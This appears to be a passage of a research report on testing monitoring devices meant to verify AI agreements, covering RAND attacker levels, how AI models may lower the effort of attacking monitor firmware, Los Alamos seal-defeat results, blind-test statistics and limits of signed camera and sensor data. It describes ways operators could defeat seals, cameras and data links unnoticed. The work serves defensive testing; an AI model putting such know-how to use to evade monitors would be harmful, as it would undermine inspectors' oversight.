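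Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of attacker "operational capacity" in a report for RAND, a US research institute, on preventing theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. In outline, the levels are: amateurs; opportunistic professionals; crime syndicates and insiders; routine operations by capable state agencies; and those agencies' top-priority operations. The report lists 38 ways of attacking and estimates how feasible each is for each kind of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later applied the same levels to protecting research know-how.

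This scale includes attackers well above the strongest that Common Criteria distinguishes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for RAND's highest security level, describes the attackers at the top as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. Common Criteria's highest category of expertise is several experts in different fields, who might all work at one good university, and it gives no extra points for expertise beyond that.

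RAND's framework treats the owner of the building as the defender, so even its top attacker may be the wrong model for testing a monitor in a rival state's data centre, where the owner is the potential attacker. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that would protect AI models from the most advanced states, partly by restricting physical access. That would help against a foreign thief, but it would not stop staff who already have access, and it could keep inspectors out. A data centre could therefore reach RAND's highest security level even if its operator could easily defeat the monitors inside.

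### Is testing pointless if a state can defeat anything?

A sceptic could argue that testing is a waste of money because a large state has the experts, equipment and time to eventually defeat any device it wants to. Common Criteria gives this argument some support. It states that a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire enough expertise and resources to defeat the protection.

But "eventually" covers everything from an afternoon to a decade, and a cheating operator cares which it is. The first section gave a condition for deterrence, in which the chance of detection times the cost of getting caught has to exceed the gain. The cost of the attack, *K*, belongs on the same side:

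*K* + (1 − *d*) × *C* > *G*

As in the first section, *d* is the chance that a cheating operator gets a clean reading, so 1 − *d* is the chance of detection. Suppose a violation is worth $100 million to the operator (*G*) and getting caught would cost it $400 million (*C*). If the attack is free, the chance of detection must be above 25% to deter the operator. If the attack costs $40 million (*K*), that threshold falls to 15%. A laboratory can try to measure both *K* and *d*.

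The cost matters most when the operator is a company or a small state. Spending $40 million would hardly deter a superpower that hopes for a decisive lead in AI, so the sceptic is largely right on this point, and deterrence has to come from the chance of detection. A rich attacker may still be caught. Money buys practice, better tools and more attempts on replicas, but the attack still has to get past an inspector, and a laboratory can measure how often it does.

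Delay is useful even if the attack eventually succeeds. If testers need four months to defeat a device, the inspectorate can plan to change the keys or replace the hardware more often than that. But the four months start when the operator first gets hold of the design, not when the device is installed. An operator that has been practising on an identical unit for a year won't be delayed, so replacing the hardware only helps if the new device differs in ways that make the old attack useless.

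The sceptic's best point is that a device may survive testing only because the team wasn't good enough to defeat it. If a team of four defeats a device in six weeks, that sets an upper limit on the effort an operator would need. If the same team fails, a better one might still succeed in five weeks, so how much the failure shows depends on the team's skill. Planting known flaws in the test units, as suggested for rival laboratories, would give some idea of that skill. Even so, no laboratory can certify that a device resists an agency whose methods are years ahead of anything public.

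The laboratory could sensibly assume the worst about some things and vary the rest. Any operator, whether a superpower or a small cloud company, has custody of the hardware, so every test should assume unlimited access between inspections. It should also assume that the operator has the full design and, unless the inspectorate can account for every unit, at least one to practise on. The assumed skill, equipment and time can depend on who the operator is. RAND's fifth level makes sense for an agreement between the United States and China, while a domestic regulator checking a commercial data centre might start at the third. That difference is becoming less reliable, because a small company can now use an AI model to supply skills it lacks.

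### How AI models change the score

AI probably helps an attacker most with firmware, the software built into a device. The attacker has to understand the code, find an error and turn it into a working attack. O'Donoghue's presentation outlines three grades of resistance to software attacks. The lowest assumes an attacker with little expertise on the target, limited time and publicly available tools. The middle grade assumes significant expertise but still limited time, and the highest assumes high expertise and a lot of time. The presentation also lists "agentic AI", meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, as a new topic under the heading of time.

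An AI model could substitute for both of the things that separate those grades. In the earlier example, the operator's attack scored 17. If a model let a proficient person do the expert's work in two weeks, the time would fall from 4 points to 2 and the expertise from 6 to 3. The total would be 12, which is Enhanced-Basic. These values are illustrative, not measured, but they show that modest help with two factors is enough to lower a device's rating by one band, even though the device itself hasn't changed. Common Criteria already allows for something similar, noting that other people may create and freely distribute attack tools that take little expertise to use.

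The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, and its results are relevant to the same two factors. The results can't be converted directly into points, because a model that completes a set exercise on an ordinary computer network might do worse on the unfamiliar firmware of a network tap, or better, since a tap may have much less code to search. To score a model's effect, a laboratory would have to give testers of known skill the same firmware with and without a current model and compare how long they took.

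AI adds less to the expertise of states than to that of other attackers, because states already employ experts, although they could use it to search more code at once. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources. If so, a laboratory can no longer assume that a company with no attack team will miss a flaw in its monitor's firmware. Testers should use the best models they can get, which also gives the monitor's maker a chance to repair the flaws they find. They should also record which models they used. A monitor's score is likely to fall as models improve, which is one reason for certificates to expire.

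AI's effect on physical attacks is harder to judge. An AI model can work on a copy of the firmware thousands of times at little cost, whereas someone opening a tamper-responding enclosure may ruin it on the first attempt and have to find another. Physical attacks also require steady hands, scarce samples and expensive instruments, which a model's advice doesn't supply. But part of the work is planning and interpreting measurements, such as the tiny changes in power use that can leak a secret, and AI might help a great deal with that. We can't tell from scores on software tasks which effect is larger. The relevant evidence would be a controlled trial in which teams of similar skill attack identical enclosures, half of them with AI help, and the laboratory records the time taken, the units destroyed and whether inspectors notice the tampering.

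## How are seals tested, and what have the tests found?

Seals are a good case for following a test from start to finish because they are among the simplest monitoring devices and the Los Alamos team attacked hundreds of designs over about 15 years. Testers define how people use and inspect the seal, obtain samples, study them, think up attacks, demonstrate the promising ones, run a blind test, propose repairs, and test again, roughly in that order.

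### The seal, its inspector and the paperwork

A seal depends on people to detect tampering. Somebody has to buy it, store it, fasten it to the right container and write down its serial number. Later, an inspector has to compare the number with the record and know what to do if something is wrong. Johnston calls all these official and unofficial procedures the "use protocol", and an assessment tests whether an attacker could get past the whole protocol. Johnston and Garcia explain that defeating a seal, unlike defeating a safe, mostly means fooling people rather than beating hardware.

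The Los Alamos team knew of at least 105 kinds of attack on seals. Most fell into ten categories, several of which concern the records, the person who fastens the seal, or the electronic reader that checks it, rather than the seal itself. Johnston (2006) observed in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* that inspectors often trust a reader that accepts a seal, even when the seal shows obvious signs of tampering. A laboratory could discover this problem only by having a real inspector use the reader during the test.

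The testers therefore need to know what the inspector actually does. Johnston and Garcia often found the protocol poorly defined or inconsistent, and security managers were often mistaken about what happened in their own programmes, so the team also talked to the staff who handled the seals. If a seal had no particular user, the team followed the manufacturer's recommended procedure. According to Johnston's *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals* (2006), the team made up a typical procedure if the manufacturer had none.

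The result can also depend on how hard the inspector looks. Johnston and Garcia graded each defeat by the most thorough inspection it would survive:

- Type 1 fools an inspector who follows the usual or recommended procedure.
- Type 2 fools one who examines the outside of the seal with unusual care.
- Type 3 fools one who also opens the seal and examines the inside.
- Type 4 survives state-of-the-art forensic analysis.

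The testers put about 15% of 289 defeats in the top grade because they could not think of any method that would detect them, though they conceded that nobody can prove such a method doesn't exist. An inspectorate learns much more from the grade than from the word "defeated", since a more careful look may be enough to counter a type 1 defeat.

### From samples to a working attack

Testers ruin some seals while learning how they work and need others for practice. Johnston and Garcia thought that the most effective assessments require dozens of samples, if not hundreds. Sponsors often gave them only one and wanted it back undamaged. Real attackers could usually get more, since most commercial manufacturers give samples away.

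After handling the samples, the team brainstormed attacks. Johnston encouraged people to suggest ones involving flying monkeys or Elvis impersonators, because a crazy idea can sometimes lead to a practical one. In his 2006 talk in Moscow, he also advised testers to look hard at any widely admired feature, since it is often the source of a serious weakness, and to concentrate on their second- and third-best attacks, which might become the best once somebody noticed an overlooked detail.

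The team starts rejecting ideas only at this point. It has to reject some because there may be hundreds of possible attacks and not enough time or money to study them all. Johnston and Garcia knew of no obvious rule for choosing, though experience seemed to help. The team examined simple attacks first, since these were usually enough to defeat a seal. This work has no natural end, because nobody can tell whether a better attack remains undiscovered. An assessment often stops when its budget runs out.

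An attack counts as demonstrated when a tester has carried it out on an intact seal. Johnston and Garcia wanted reports to state how many attacks the team had devised, partly demonstrated, fully demonstrated and practised to perfection. For each attack, they wanted the report to give the time and cost of developing it and of carrying it out, the preparation needed elsewhere, any inside information used, and the size and weight of the tools. They also recommended handing over samples of attacked seals for inspectors to use in training.

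### The blind test

After testers show that they can open and reclose a seal, they still need to find out whether an inspector would notice. In a blind test, inspectors receive a mixture of attacked and untouched seals without knowing which are which. In a double-blind test, the people running the session don't know either, so they cannot give the answer away by accident.

Suppose the inspectors catch all *n* attacked seals. If their true detection rate is *p*, the chance of this perfect score is *p*ⁿ. The 95% lower bound on the detection rate is the value of *p* that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

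*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attacked seals, all detected | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A perfect score on ten seals is therefore compatible with inspectors who miss one in four. For larger tests with no misses, the lower bound on the detection rate is close to 1 − 3/*n*, so halving the possible miss rate takes about twice as many seals. If inspectors catch 29 of 30 attacked seals instead of all 30, the bound falls from 90% to about 85%. Establishing a detection rate of at least 95% takes 59 attacked seals with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

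If inspectors catch all 59 attacks in a test, the chance *d* that a cheating operator gets a clean reading with those attacks is at most about 0.05. A clean inspection then multiplies the odds that the operator is honest by at least 20.

The bound covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Suppose they attack the 59 seals in three different ways, using each method on about 20 seals. If inspectors catch every attack, the test establishes a detection rate of at least 95% for the mixture, but only about 86% for each method. Establishing 95% for each would take 177 attacked seals, 59 for each method.

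An average detection rate across a mixture of attacks is also the wrong measure, because the operator chooses the attack. If inspectors always catch nine methods and never catch a tenth, a test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 90%, but an operator who has practised on replicas will use the tenth every time. The laboratory should therefore report the detection rate for each attack separately, and the inspectorate should plan around the lowest. Testing more seals cannot put a bound on the detection rate for an attack that nobody thought of.

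The formula also assumes that examinations are independent, but ten seals attacked in the same way and shown to the same person are closer to one observation than to ten. Suppose one inspector in five cannot see a particular trace and the other four always can. Six inspectors who each examine ten attacked seals would have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of detecting all 60 attacks, and the formula would then give a lower bound of 95% when the true detection rate is 80%. In this case, adding inspectors helps much more than adding seals.

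Showing that a seal fails takes far fewer tests than showing that inspectors will catch an attack. If inspectors miss ten attacked seals out of ten, the same formula gives the attack a success rate of at least 74%, which is high enough to make it worthwhile for an operator with a lot to gain.

### Why untouched seals belong in the test

If a test includes no untouched seals, an inspector could get a perfect score by reporting that every seal was tampered with. At a conference on security seals, Johnston's group asked 72 tamper-detection experts to identify which food and drug products had been tampered with. One of the group's undergraduates had prepared the products quickly with readily available materials. The experts did no better than random guessing. Guessing by coin toss would catch about half of the altered products, which can look like partial success unless one also counts the untouched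 products wrongly flagged.

The same formula gives an upper limit on false alarms. If inspectors accept all 59 untouched seals in a test, their false-alarm rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. That limit is far too high for most inspectorates. An inspectorate that checks 1,000 seals a year, two of which the operator has attacked, could make about 50 false accusations and at most two correct ones. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 untouched seals with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

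Ordinary wear and faults make tampering harder to detect. *Towards Better Tamper and Intrusion Detection* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2003) gives a rule of thumb that about 2% of inspected seals are doubtful, with a range from 0.1% to 5%. The causes include manufacturing defects, installation mistakes, battery failure and accidental damage, as well as tampering. At 2%, an inspectorate that checks 1,000 seals a year would find 20 doubtful ones, any of which could have been tampered with. The untouched seals in a blind test should therefore include some that are worn or badly fitted.

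An inspector can usually miss fewer attacks by raising more false alarms, and people tend to do this when they are being tested. In one Los Alamos trial, volunteers tried to tell genuine impressions of an ancient kind of clay seal from counterfeits. The team told them that only a small minority were counterfeit, but they still called far too many fake and were wrong nearly a third of the time. Johnston and Garcia add that when professional inspectors are tested, managers often send their best people, who are on high alert and often depart from their usual procedure. Laboratory results are therefore likely to overstate how many attacks inspectors would catch on a routine visit.

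Slipping attacked seals into routine inspections without warning would be more realistic. But this is hard to arrange inside a secure facility without alerting the staff, and a realistic test may be too risky around something like nuclear weapons.

### Repairs, and testing the repairs

A good assessment proposes more fixes than the user is likely to adopt. Many involve inspection more than hardware. For example, few inspectors carry a genuine seal to compare with the one they are checking, and giving them one costs very little.

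*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) states in its abstract that users "almost never" make even the simple changes that could dramatically improve a seal. Johnston and Garcia describe a manager who is distressed by a serious weakness and asks whether there is a simple fix. There usually is, so the manager relaxes and never applies it.

A repair can also introduce a new weakness. Ideally, testers would reassess a seal after every change, but Johnston and Garcia found that this rarely happened. Repeating the old attack shows only whether the repair stopped it, so testers also have to look for new attacks on the repaired seal.

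### What the Los Alamos team found

In 1995, Johnston, Garcia and Grace reported in *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* that they had learned to defeat all 79 of the passive seals (those that need no electrical power) they examined. Some were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. Two years later, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia extended the work to 94 designs, three of them electronic, and demonstrated 132 successful attacks, with at least one against every seal. The 2002 study brought the totals to 198 designs and 289 attacks. By 2006 the team had reached 244 designs and 393 attacks without finding a seal it could not defeat.

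These numbers look like running totals, so adding them would count many seals more than once. The 1997 paper describes itself as an extension of the 1995 work. The library record for the 2002 study calls its 198 seals "additional", but the team's 2003 slides give 198 as the number of different seals studied.

All the times below are for one well-practised person working alone with low-tech methods.

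| | 1997 | 2002–03 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal designs | 94 | 198 | 244 |
| Successful attacks | 132 | 289 | 393 |
| Attacks included in the averages | All | All | Fastest on each seal |
| Time to carry out: mean (median) | 4.3 min | 3.9 min (1.4 min) | 1.4 min (43 s) |
| Cost of tools and supplies: mean (median) | $56 | $126 ($8) | $78 ($5) |
| Time to devise: mean (median) | Not given | 6.1 h (36 min) | 2.3 h (12 min) |
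| Correlation between seal price and attack time | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The 2006 average leaves out the slower attacks on each seal, so the fall in the average time from 3.9 minutes to 1.4 does not mean that seals got worse. The medians are a better guide than the means because a few slow and expensive attacks pull the means up. In the 198-seal study, times ranged from three seconds to two hours, and costs from two cents to $3,000.

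The times cover only work at the container, not preparation and practice, which could take much longer. That omission matters less when the attacker is an operator with months to prepare. Johnston thought the time needed to devise an attack was the most informative figure. If a small team can usually think of a successful attack in 12 minutes, an operator's engineers probably can too. They could then repeat it cheaply, since attacking another seal of the same design cost a median of nine cents.

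More expensive seals were only slightly harder to defeat. The correlation between price and attack time was 0.10, so price accounts for about 1% of the variation in attack time. In the 2006 data, each extra dollar of price added 0.3 seconds on average. In the 1997 study, each extra dollar added about 50 cents to the cost of an attack.

This result warrants caution because prices varied by a factor of 10,000, and over such a range a linear correlation can depend heavily on a few very expensive seals. Only six of the 198 seals were electronic, so at that stage there was little evidence about high-tech seals in particular. Johnston limited his conclusion to electronic seals as people then designed and used them. But an inspectorate certainly can't take a high price as evidence of security.

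In 2006, Johnston judged that 60% of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, most often changes to how people install and inspect the seal. Another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were harder or more expensive. Sponsors rarely paid for rigorous tests of the countermeasures, so the 60% figure is probably in large part an expert estimate and deserves less confidence than the finding that the attacks succeeded.

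### How much the results can bear

The team counted a seal as defeated when an attack reliably fooled the inspection procedure in use for it. But the evidence that the attack would fool anyone varied a great deal, and Johnston published a breakdown:

| How the team knew that the attack worked | Share of the 393 attacks |
|---|---|
| Rigorous blind or double-blind tests with real users or inspectors | 7% |
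| Users or inspectors examined attacked seals less formally and could not detect the attack | 7% |
| Users or inspectors watched a demonstration and called the attack viable | 22% |
| A briefing convinced the users | 30% |
| The team's own judgement, with no user available | 34% |

About 28 attacks were rigorously tested, and for nearly two-thirds of the attacks, nobody outside the team had watched a demonstration. A user who only hears a briefing may agree too readily that an attack would work, when a careful inspector would have noticed something. But users had little to gain by admitting that someone could fool their own inspectors. Johnston also argued that extremely realistic tests are probably unnecessary when an attack is simple, quick and cheap, as most of these were.

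The claim that all 244 seals could be defeated is therefore weaker than it sounds, since a third of the attacks are supported only by the team's own opinion. But the overall result is hard to dismiss. If half of the attacks that were never tested on an inspector failed, well over a hundred would still work, and one working attack is enough to defeat a seal.

The summaries give no method for choosing the seals, and paying sponsors wanted particular ones examined. The 94 designs in the 1997 study included 28 adhesive tapes and 18 metal cable seals, but only two passive fibre-optic seals. Johnston estimated that more than 5,000 types of modern seal existed, so the 244 tested were about 5% of them. Defeating all 244 would imply, by the formula above, that the team could defeat at least 98.8% of all seals, but only if the sample was random. The summaries also give the number of successful attacks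 but not the number of failed ones. The results are good evidence that ordinary seals of the time were weak, but they provide little information about the best one available.

Of the 244 designs, 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world, and Johnston wrote that even these could be defeated without a sophisticated attack. This does not show that an inspectorate using them would have missed a diversion. Los Alamos National Laboratory stressed in 1997 that seals are one part of a security programme, and that defeating a seal does not mean the whole programme has failed.

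The newest of these figures date from 2006, so they can't be used to predict reliably how a seal designed since then would perform, especially an electronic one. Some of the old results may still apply, since the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International says the security of nuclear seals has advanced little over many decades. But the IAEA has since involved assessors in the design of at least one seal, as the second section described, and the 2006 averages should not be applied to a seal improved in that way. It is more sensible to test the current model by attacking it.

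Other national laboratories have tested seals for other purposes. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tamper-indicating devices and safeguards seals evaluation test report. Volume 1* rates seals for US Energy Department sites on how well they withstood handling and tampering. These comparative ratings help a buyer choose between products, unlike averages over hundreds of unnamed seals. PNNL, another US laboratory, tested how well candidate seals for a storage site at Mayak in Russia withstood environmental conditions. Its report left out the results of a parallel vulnerability assessment at Los Alamos, so it does not show which of the seals could resist tampering.

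### New Jersey's voting machines

Most of the evidence so far comes from one team, which also had better seals of its own to promote. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist outside that team, came to a similar conclusion. He was an expert witness in a lawsuit over whether New Jersey could constitutionally hold elections on voting machines that kept no paper record. Anyone who replaced the software in such a machine could change the count, and there would be no paper record to check it against. In *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, Appel (2011) writes that the state came to rely on seals as its main protection against this.

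New Jersey's voting machines had hardly any seals at first. After Appel's first report, the judge asked how the State meant to secure them. Appel writes in Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* that the answer was "more seals". For the November 2008 election, officials added three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a screw cap to the existing plastic strap.

Until then Appel had read about the weakness of seals but had never tried to defeat one. He found that he could easily defeat the new ones and explained this to the court in a supplementary report. According to his account on the blog Freedom to Tinker, the State announced in January 2009 that it was abandoning all of them for different seals, and he obtained samples of those as well. The plaintiffs also asked Johnston to study the State's proposals. According to CTVotersCount's *NJ chain of custody six unsuccessful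 attempts to seal voting machines*, there were six failed attempts to seal the machines.

Appel concluded that every set of seals and procedures he examined was ineffective against software fraud. He was an expert witness rather than a neutral tester, but the opposing side had every reason to expose his mistakes and instead withdrew the seals. His inexperience makes the result more worrying because it suggests that the Los Alamos team didn't need unusual talent to succeed. The seals should also have been tested before use, but they had already gone onto the machines in October 2008 when he defeated them.

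Much of the trouble lay outside the seals. Appel set out conditions that all have to hold before numbered seals can give effective protection:

- The seal is in place whenever the attacker has access.
- The attacker cannot get round it.
- It is hard to put the same seal back, or to fit a different one, without leaving evidence.
- Officials keep protected records of the serial numbers, inspect the seals at the right times, and have a procedure for what to do if they suspect tampering.

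The first condition failed for some insiders because the machines needed maintenance about once a year with the cover off, and a seal cannot record what a technician does while it is legitimately removed. Poll workers were also supposed to write down the serial number of one seal at the close of voting. According to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*, dozens of reports obtained through an open-records request showed that they forgot about half the time, a lapse that a blind test of the seal alone would have missed.

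Appel also considered an attacker who cuts the seals without opening the machine, which would cast doubt on an honest election. If officials threw out the results whenever they found a broken seal, anyone could cancel a vote in a district they expected to lose.

In elections, the public also needs assurance, as much as officials do. In Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011), Appel argued that party and public witnesses would need to be able to train on the particular seals in use, and people would need to be able to debate openly whether the procedures worked. He knew of nowhere that had tried this. The court ordered New Jersey to take security measures, but when something went wrong in one county's June 2011 primary, Freedom to Tinker reported that officials had not effectively carried them out.

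## How are cameras, sensors and their data tested?

A seal only has to show whether someone opened it, but a camera or radiation sensor produces thousands of readings between inspections. An operator could falsify those readings at any stage between the event in the building and the review of the record, so testers attack each stage in turn.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes monitors beside the route spent fuel takes from a reactor to its storage pond. Detectors turn the neutrons and gamma rays from a passing fuel assembly into electrical signals. A computer in a tamper-indicating cabinet stores the data until an inspector collects them or the system transmits them to the IAEA. A reviewer then compares the record with the operator's declaration.

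### From the event to the reviewer

The operator has different opportunities at each stage, so a laboratory needs a separate measurement and a separate standard for a pass.

| Stage | What the operator could influence | What a laboratory measures | What would count as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Route, shielding, lighting, objects in the way | How often the device registers staged events in the worst conditions an operator could create | Detection above an agreed rate, or a warning that something is blocking the view |
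| Detector | Temperature, magnetic fields, power | Readings across the specified range and beyond it | No condition gives a plausible wrong reading without a fault warning |
| Electronics before signing | Cables and connectors that carry an unsigned signal | Whether testers can alter or replace the signal unnoticed | No unnoticed change within an agreed level of effort |
| Signing key | Casing and power supply | Effort needed to extract or misuse the key, and whether intrusion erases it | The key is gone before testers can read it, in every trial |
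| Data link | Blocking, delaying or repeating messages | Response to altered, repeated and missing messages | The receiver rejects every altered or repeated message and reports every gap |
| Storage | Power cuts, activity that fills the memory | Records lost over a full period between inspections | No loss without a trace |
| Reviewer | How ordinary the scene looks, how many false alarms there are | Blind tests with staged recordings | Detection and false-alarm rates within agreed limits |

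Tests of the data link can require near-perfect results because software can check every message. At the first and last stages, a pass is always expressed as a rate, which depends on how well the testers imitate a determined operator.

A laboratory testing whether a camera would catch someone removing an item should time people who have practised. The IAEA sets its cameras to record at least two images if an item moves, so that the reviewer can see which way it went. If removing an item takes ten minutes and the camera takes a picture every five, the removal will appear in at least two pictures. But if a well-rehearsed crew needs only four minutes, a removal that starts at a random moment has a 20% chance of falling between pictures, and a crew that knows the camera's timing can avoid being photographed at all.

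Storage needs a similar test. One IAEA camera system in use in 2011 held up to 150,000 images, depending on the compression. At one image a minute, the memory would take 104 days to fill. ESARDA's *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) gives the example of an inspector who is away for three months, which is slightly shorter. (ESARDA is a European association for safeguards research, and the chapter dates from 2008.) But if movement in the scene triggered extra images and doubled the rate, the memory would be full after 52 days. Testers need to run the camera in front of both busy and quiet scenes, and check whether it stops recording or overwrites old images when its memory is full.

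Before installation, the IAEA runs every unattended system for at least 90 days on simulated signals. This is a sensible way to find manufacturing defects and configuration errors, but it tests reliability rather than resistance to tampering. If the simulated signals enter the electronics directly, it also leaves the detector untested. One run without a failure is weak evidence of a low failure rate. By the formula used for seals, it gives a 95% lower confidence bound of only 5% on the chance that a unit would get through another such period without failing. If thirty units all ran without failing, the bound would rise to 90%.

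### What a digital signature proves

To sign a reading, a device computes a hash of it and processes the hash with a private key stored in the device. The reviewer's software checks the result with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the reading. The signed data can also include a counter or a time, which prevents an operator from passing off last week's picture as new.

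If the key has stayed inside the device, a valid signature proves that the data came from that device and that nobody has changed them since signing. It gives no evidence about what happened before then. A camera pointed at a false scene produces a validly signed record of it, and if someone alters the signal between a detector and its electronics, the device signs the altered signal. The reviewer's software correctly reports that the data are authentic in both cases. A power meter on an AI server would have the same limitation.

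ESARDA concludes that authenticating data requires tamper-indicating hardware as well as cryptography. It also matters where in the device the data is signed. In 2011, the standard IAEA camera module digitised and authenticated images from an ordinary video camera, so the signal travelled some distance unsigned. The agency planned to start replacing that module in 2012 with its "next generation surveillance system". According to a later IAEA article, the new camera has a secure core that protects the optical sensor and the critical electronics. This leaves less unsigned wiring for an attacker to reach, but it doesn't protect the space in front of the lens.

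### Checking that the reading is true

The most direct remedy is to add a second sensor of a different kind. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a credible diversion route with two devices, such as a seal and a camera, that work independently and share no tampering or failure mode. If each device misses 10% of violations and the misses are independent, the pair misses 1%. But if there is a 5% chance that the operator has one method that defeats both, the figure rises to about 6%. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the shared weakness, so testers should attack the two devices together and focus on anything both depend on, such as a power supply or a clock.

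An inspectorate can also send the sensor a random challenge, such as a newly chosen pattern of flashes from a lamp in the camera's view. A false scene prepared in advance would match a pattern of 20 on-or-off flashes about once in a million attempts. An operator who could copy the flashes into the false scene as they happened would still pass, so testers have to measure how quickly a genuine camera responds and how much delay the check allows. The lamp also needs protection. A challenge tests only the parts it passes through, so an electrical test pulse that enters behind a radiation detector cannot show whether the detector is shielded from radiation.

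Monitoring devices also produce state-of-health records, which report their temperature, battery level, faults and signs of tampering. In 2011 the IAEA reviewed these records daily for systems it monitored remotely, although a review could be up to three working days late. It wanted all of them authenticated and some kept secret for a time, because an attacker could use a report of a failed backup battery to decide when to cut the main power. A laboratory can find out how useful the records are with a blind test in which technicians try to tell staged attacks from innocent faults.

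Seals and sensors on the housing protect the electronics and the key. One of the IAEA's electronic seals, a small device that it can connect to its cameras, uses switches and a foil of fine wires to detect attempts to open or drill the seal's housing. If the seal detects an attempt, it erases its keys. An internal battery that lasts about ten years keeps this working without other power. The seal also uses light pulses to check an optical fibre loop about eight times a second. The IAEA stated in 2011 that there was no known method of splicing the fibre between pulses, but how reassuring that is depends on who had tried and with what equipment.

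### What is public about the IAEA's cameras

The IAEA maintained about 1,000 cameras at 170 sites in 2011. The later IAEA article reports over 1,400 cameras, together with 400 radiation and other sensors. According to the article, the new cameras have three layers of cryptographic protection, several layers of tamper indication, and batteries that can run them for long periods without outside power.

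In 2011 the IAEA was also developing a laser range finder to counter tampering in front of the lens. It could presumably detect an object much closer to the camera than the scene should be. A laboratory could test it by placing false scenes at different distances and recording which ones it fails to detect.

The IAEA's unattended monitoring systems undergo vulnerability assessments, as its seals do. The IAEA briefly reports that, at the sites examined, the assessors thought the equipment protecting the systems' network links was properly configured and protected the devices behind it. The 2011 description gives no comparable result for the cameras, and no figures for the time or skill needed to defeat one.

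Some of the testers have had codebreaking skills that few commercial laboratories could match. *Design and testing digital video data authentication and encryption* describes a device for signing and encrypting video, based on a concept agreed between the IAEA, the European inspectorate Euratom and the developer. The Defence Signals Directorate, Australia's signals-intelligence agency at the time, investigated the device's technical and cryptographic vulnerabilities.

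A test result also has to remain valid for as long as the camera is in use, and a camera that resists every known attack when it is installed could face very different ones before it is retired. *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* predicted that the IAEA would need new cameras from 2025, as the current technology became obsolete, and called for replacements that would work for at least ten years.

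### Equipment shared with the operator

Sometimes the inspectorate uses a sensor that belongs to the operator. The IAEA describes a network of 142 neutron detectors that tracks plutonium powder in a processing area. The operator owns the network, and both sides use it. Sharing saves money and space, but the operator learns the equipment in detail and can see its readings.

An operator who can see the readings but not alter them could still exploit them. If the operator also knows the instrument's accuracy, they could make false declarations that stay within the margin of error. The IAEA gives this as a reason to keep some measurements confidential, possibly until the instrument is recalibrated. This may not be possible with a shared sensor, so testers have to assume that the operator knows the instrument's errors as well as the inspectorate does.

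IAEA rules account for some of the extra risk. According to IAEA slides on joint use, the system must undergo a vulnerability analysis as the two parties will actually use it, in addition to the analysis done when the agency first authorised the instrument. A detector that was secure in an IAEA cabinet may no longer be secure once a cable runs from it to the operator's control room. The head of the safeguards department also has to approve each arrangement. If shared equipment doesn't meet the requirements, the parties have to agree on compensating measures case by case.

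Older camera technology can make it impossible to sign the data. Simone Rocchi of the IAEA explains that analogue cameras are still necessary in some places with high radiation or little space, and that an analogue signal sometimes has to be shared with the facility's own camera system. In 2013 the agency began testing a commercial chip that monitors the wiring for changes in real time. Because the chip checks the cable physically instead of checking the data mathematically, a laboratory has to measure how small a change it can detect and how often ordinary vibration or heat causes false alarms.

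Another approach is to copy the operator's data. *Enhanced Data Authentication System* describes a device, EDAS, that branches off a secure copy of the signal from an operator's instrument and sends it to the inspectorate. The inspector needs to know that the copy is true and complete, and the operator needs to know that the branch won't endanger the plant. According to *Testing The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (2014), Sandia National Laboratories, which developed the device, and two European Commission departments, one responsible for energy and the other for research, each planned to run different tests on the prototypes. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, describes an extended trial with Euratom at the Springfields nuclear fuel plant.

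EDAS could pass all these tests and still deliver false information. If the operator has tampered with a weighing scale, EDAS will send the wrong weight to the inspectorate unchanged. Thomas and colleagues therefore present it as a possible complement to the inspectorate's own instruments, useful for working out what happened when something looks odd.

### The European digital tachograph

A tachograph records how long the driver of a lorry or coach spends at the wheel. It is a useful comparison because the operator has a commercial motive to cheat, the law requires security certification, and inspectors stop millions of vehicles to check. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) puts staff at 30–40% of a haulier's operating costs, so a firm that ignores the limits on driving time can undercut its competitors.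 In almost every member state, at least 80% of hauliers had fewer than ten employees. Firms that small could hardly have run an attack laboratory, but they could buy products designed for tampering with tachographs.

The digital version became compulsory in vehicles registered from May 2006. A sensor on the gearbox detects motion and sends a signal along a cable to a unit in the cab, which stores the record and also writes it to the driver's personal smart card. The law required certification at the High level of ITSEC, a European set of security evaluation criteria that preceded Common Criteria. (The Commission's document calls ITSEC a certifying body, which is a mistake.)

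Official estimates of cheating differed widely:

- Member states reported about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks during 2007 and 2008, or roughly 3%. This includes misuse as well as manipulation.
- UK authorities found fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of their checks, according to figures that two European associations of traffic police and inspectors gave the Commission informally.
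- For the whole fleet, the Commission assumed that 2% of vehicles were breaking the tachograph rules and put this at 45,000 vehicles. But 2% of the six million vehicles that it counted as having tachographs would be 120,000.

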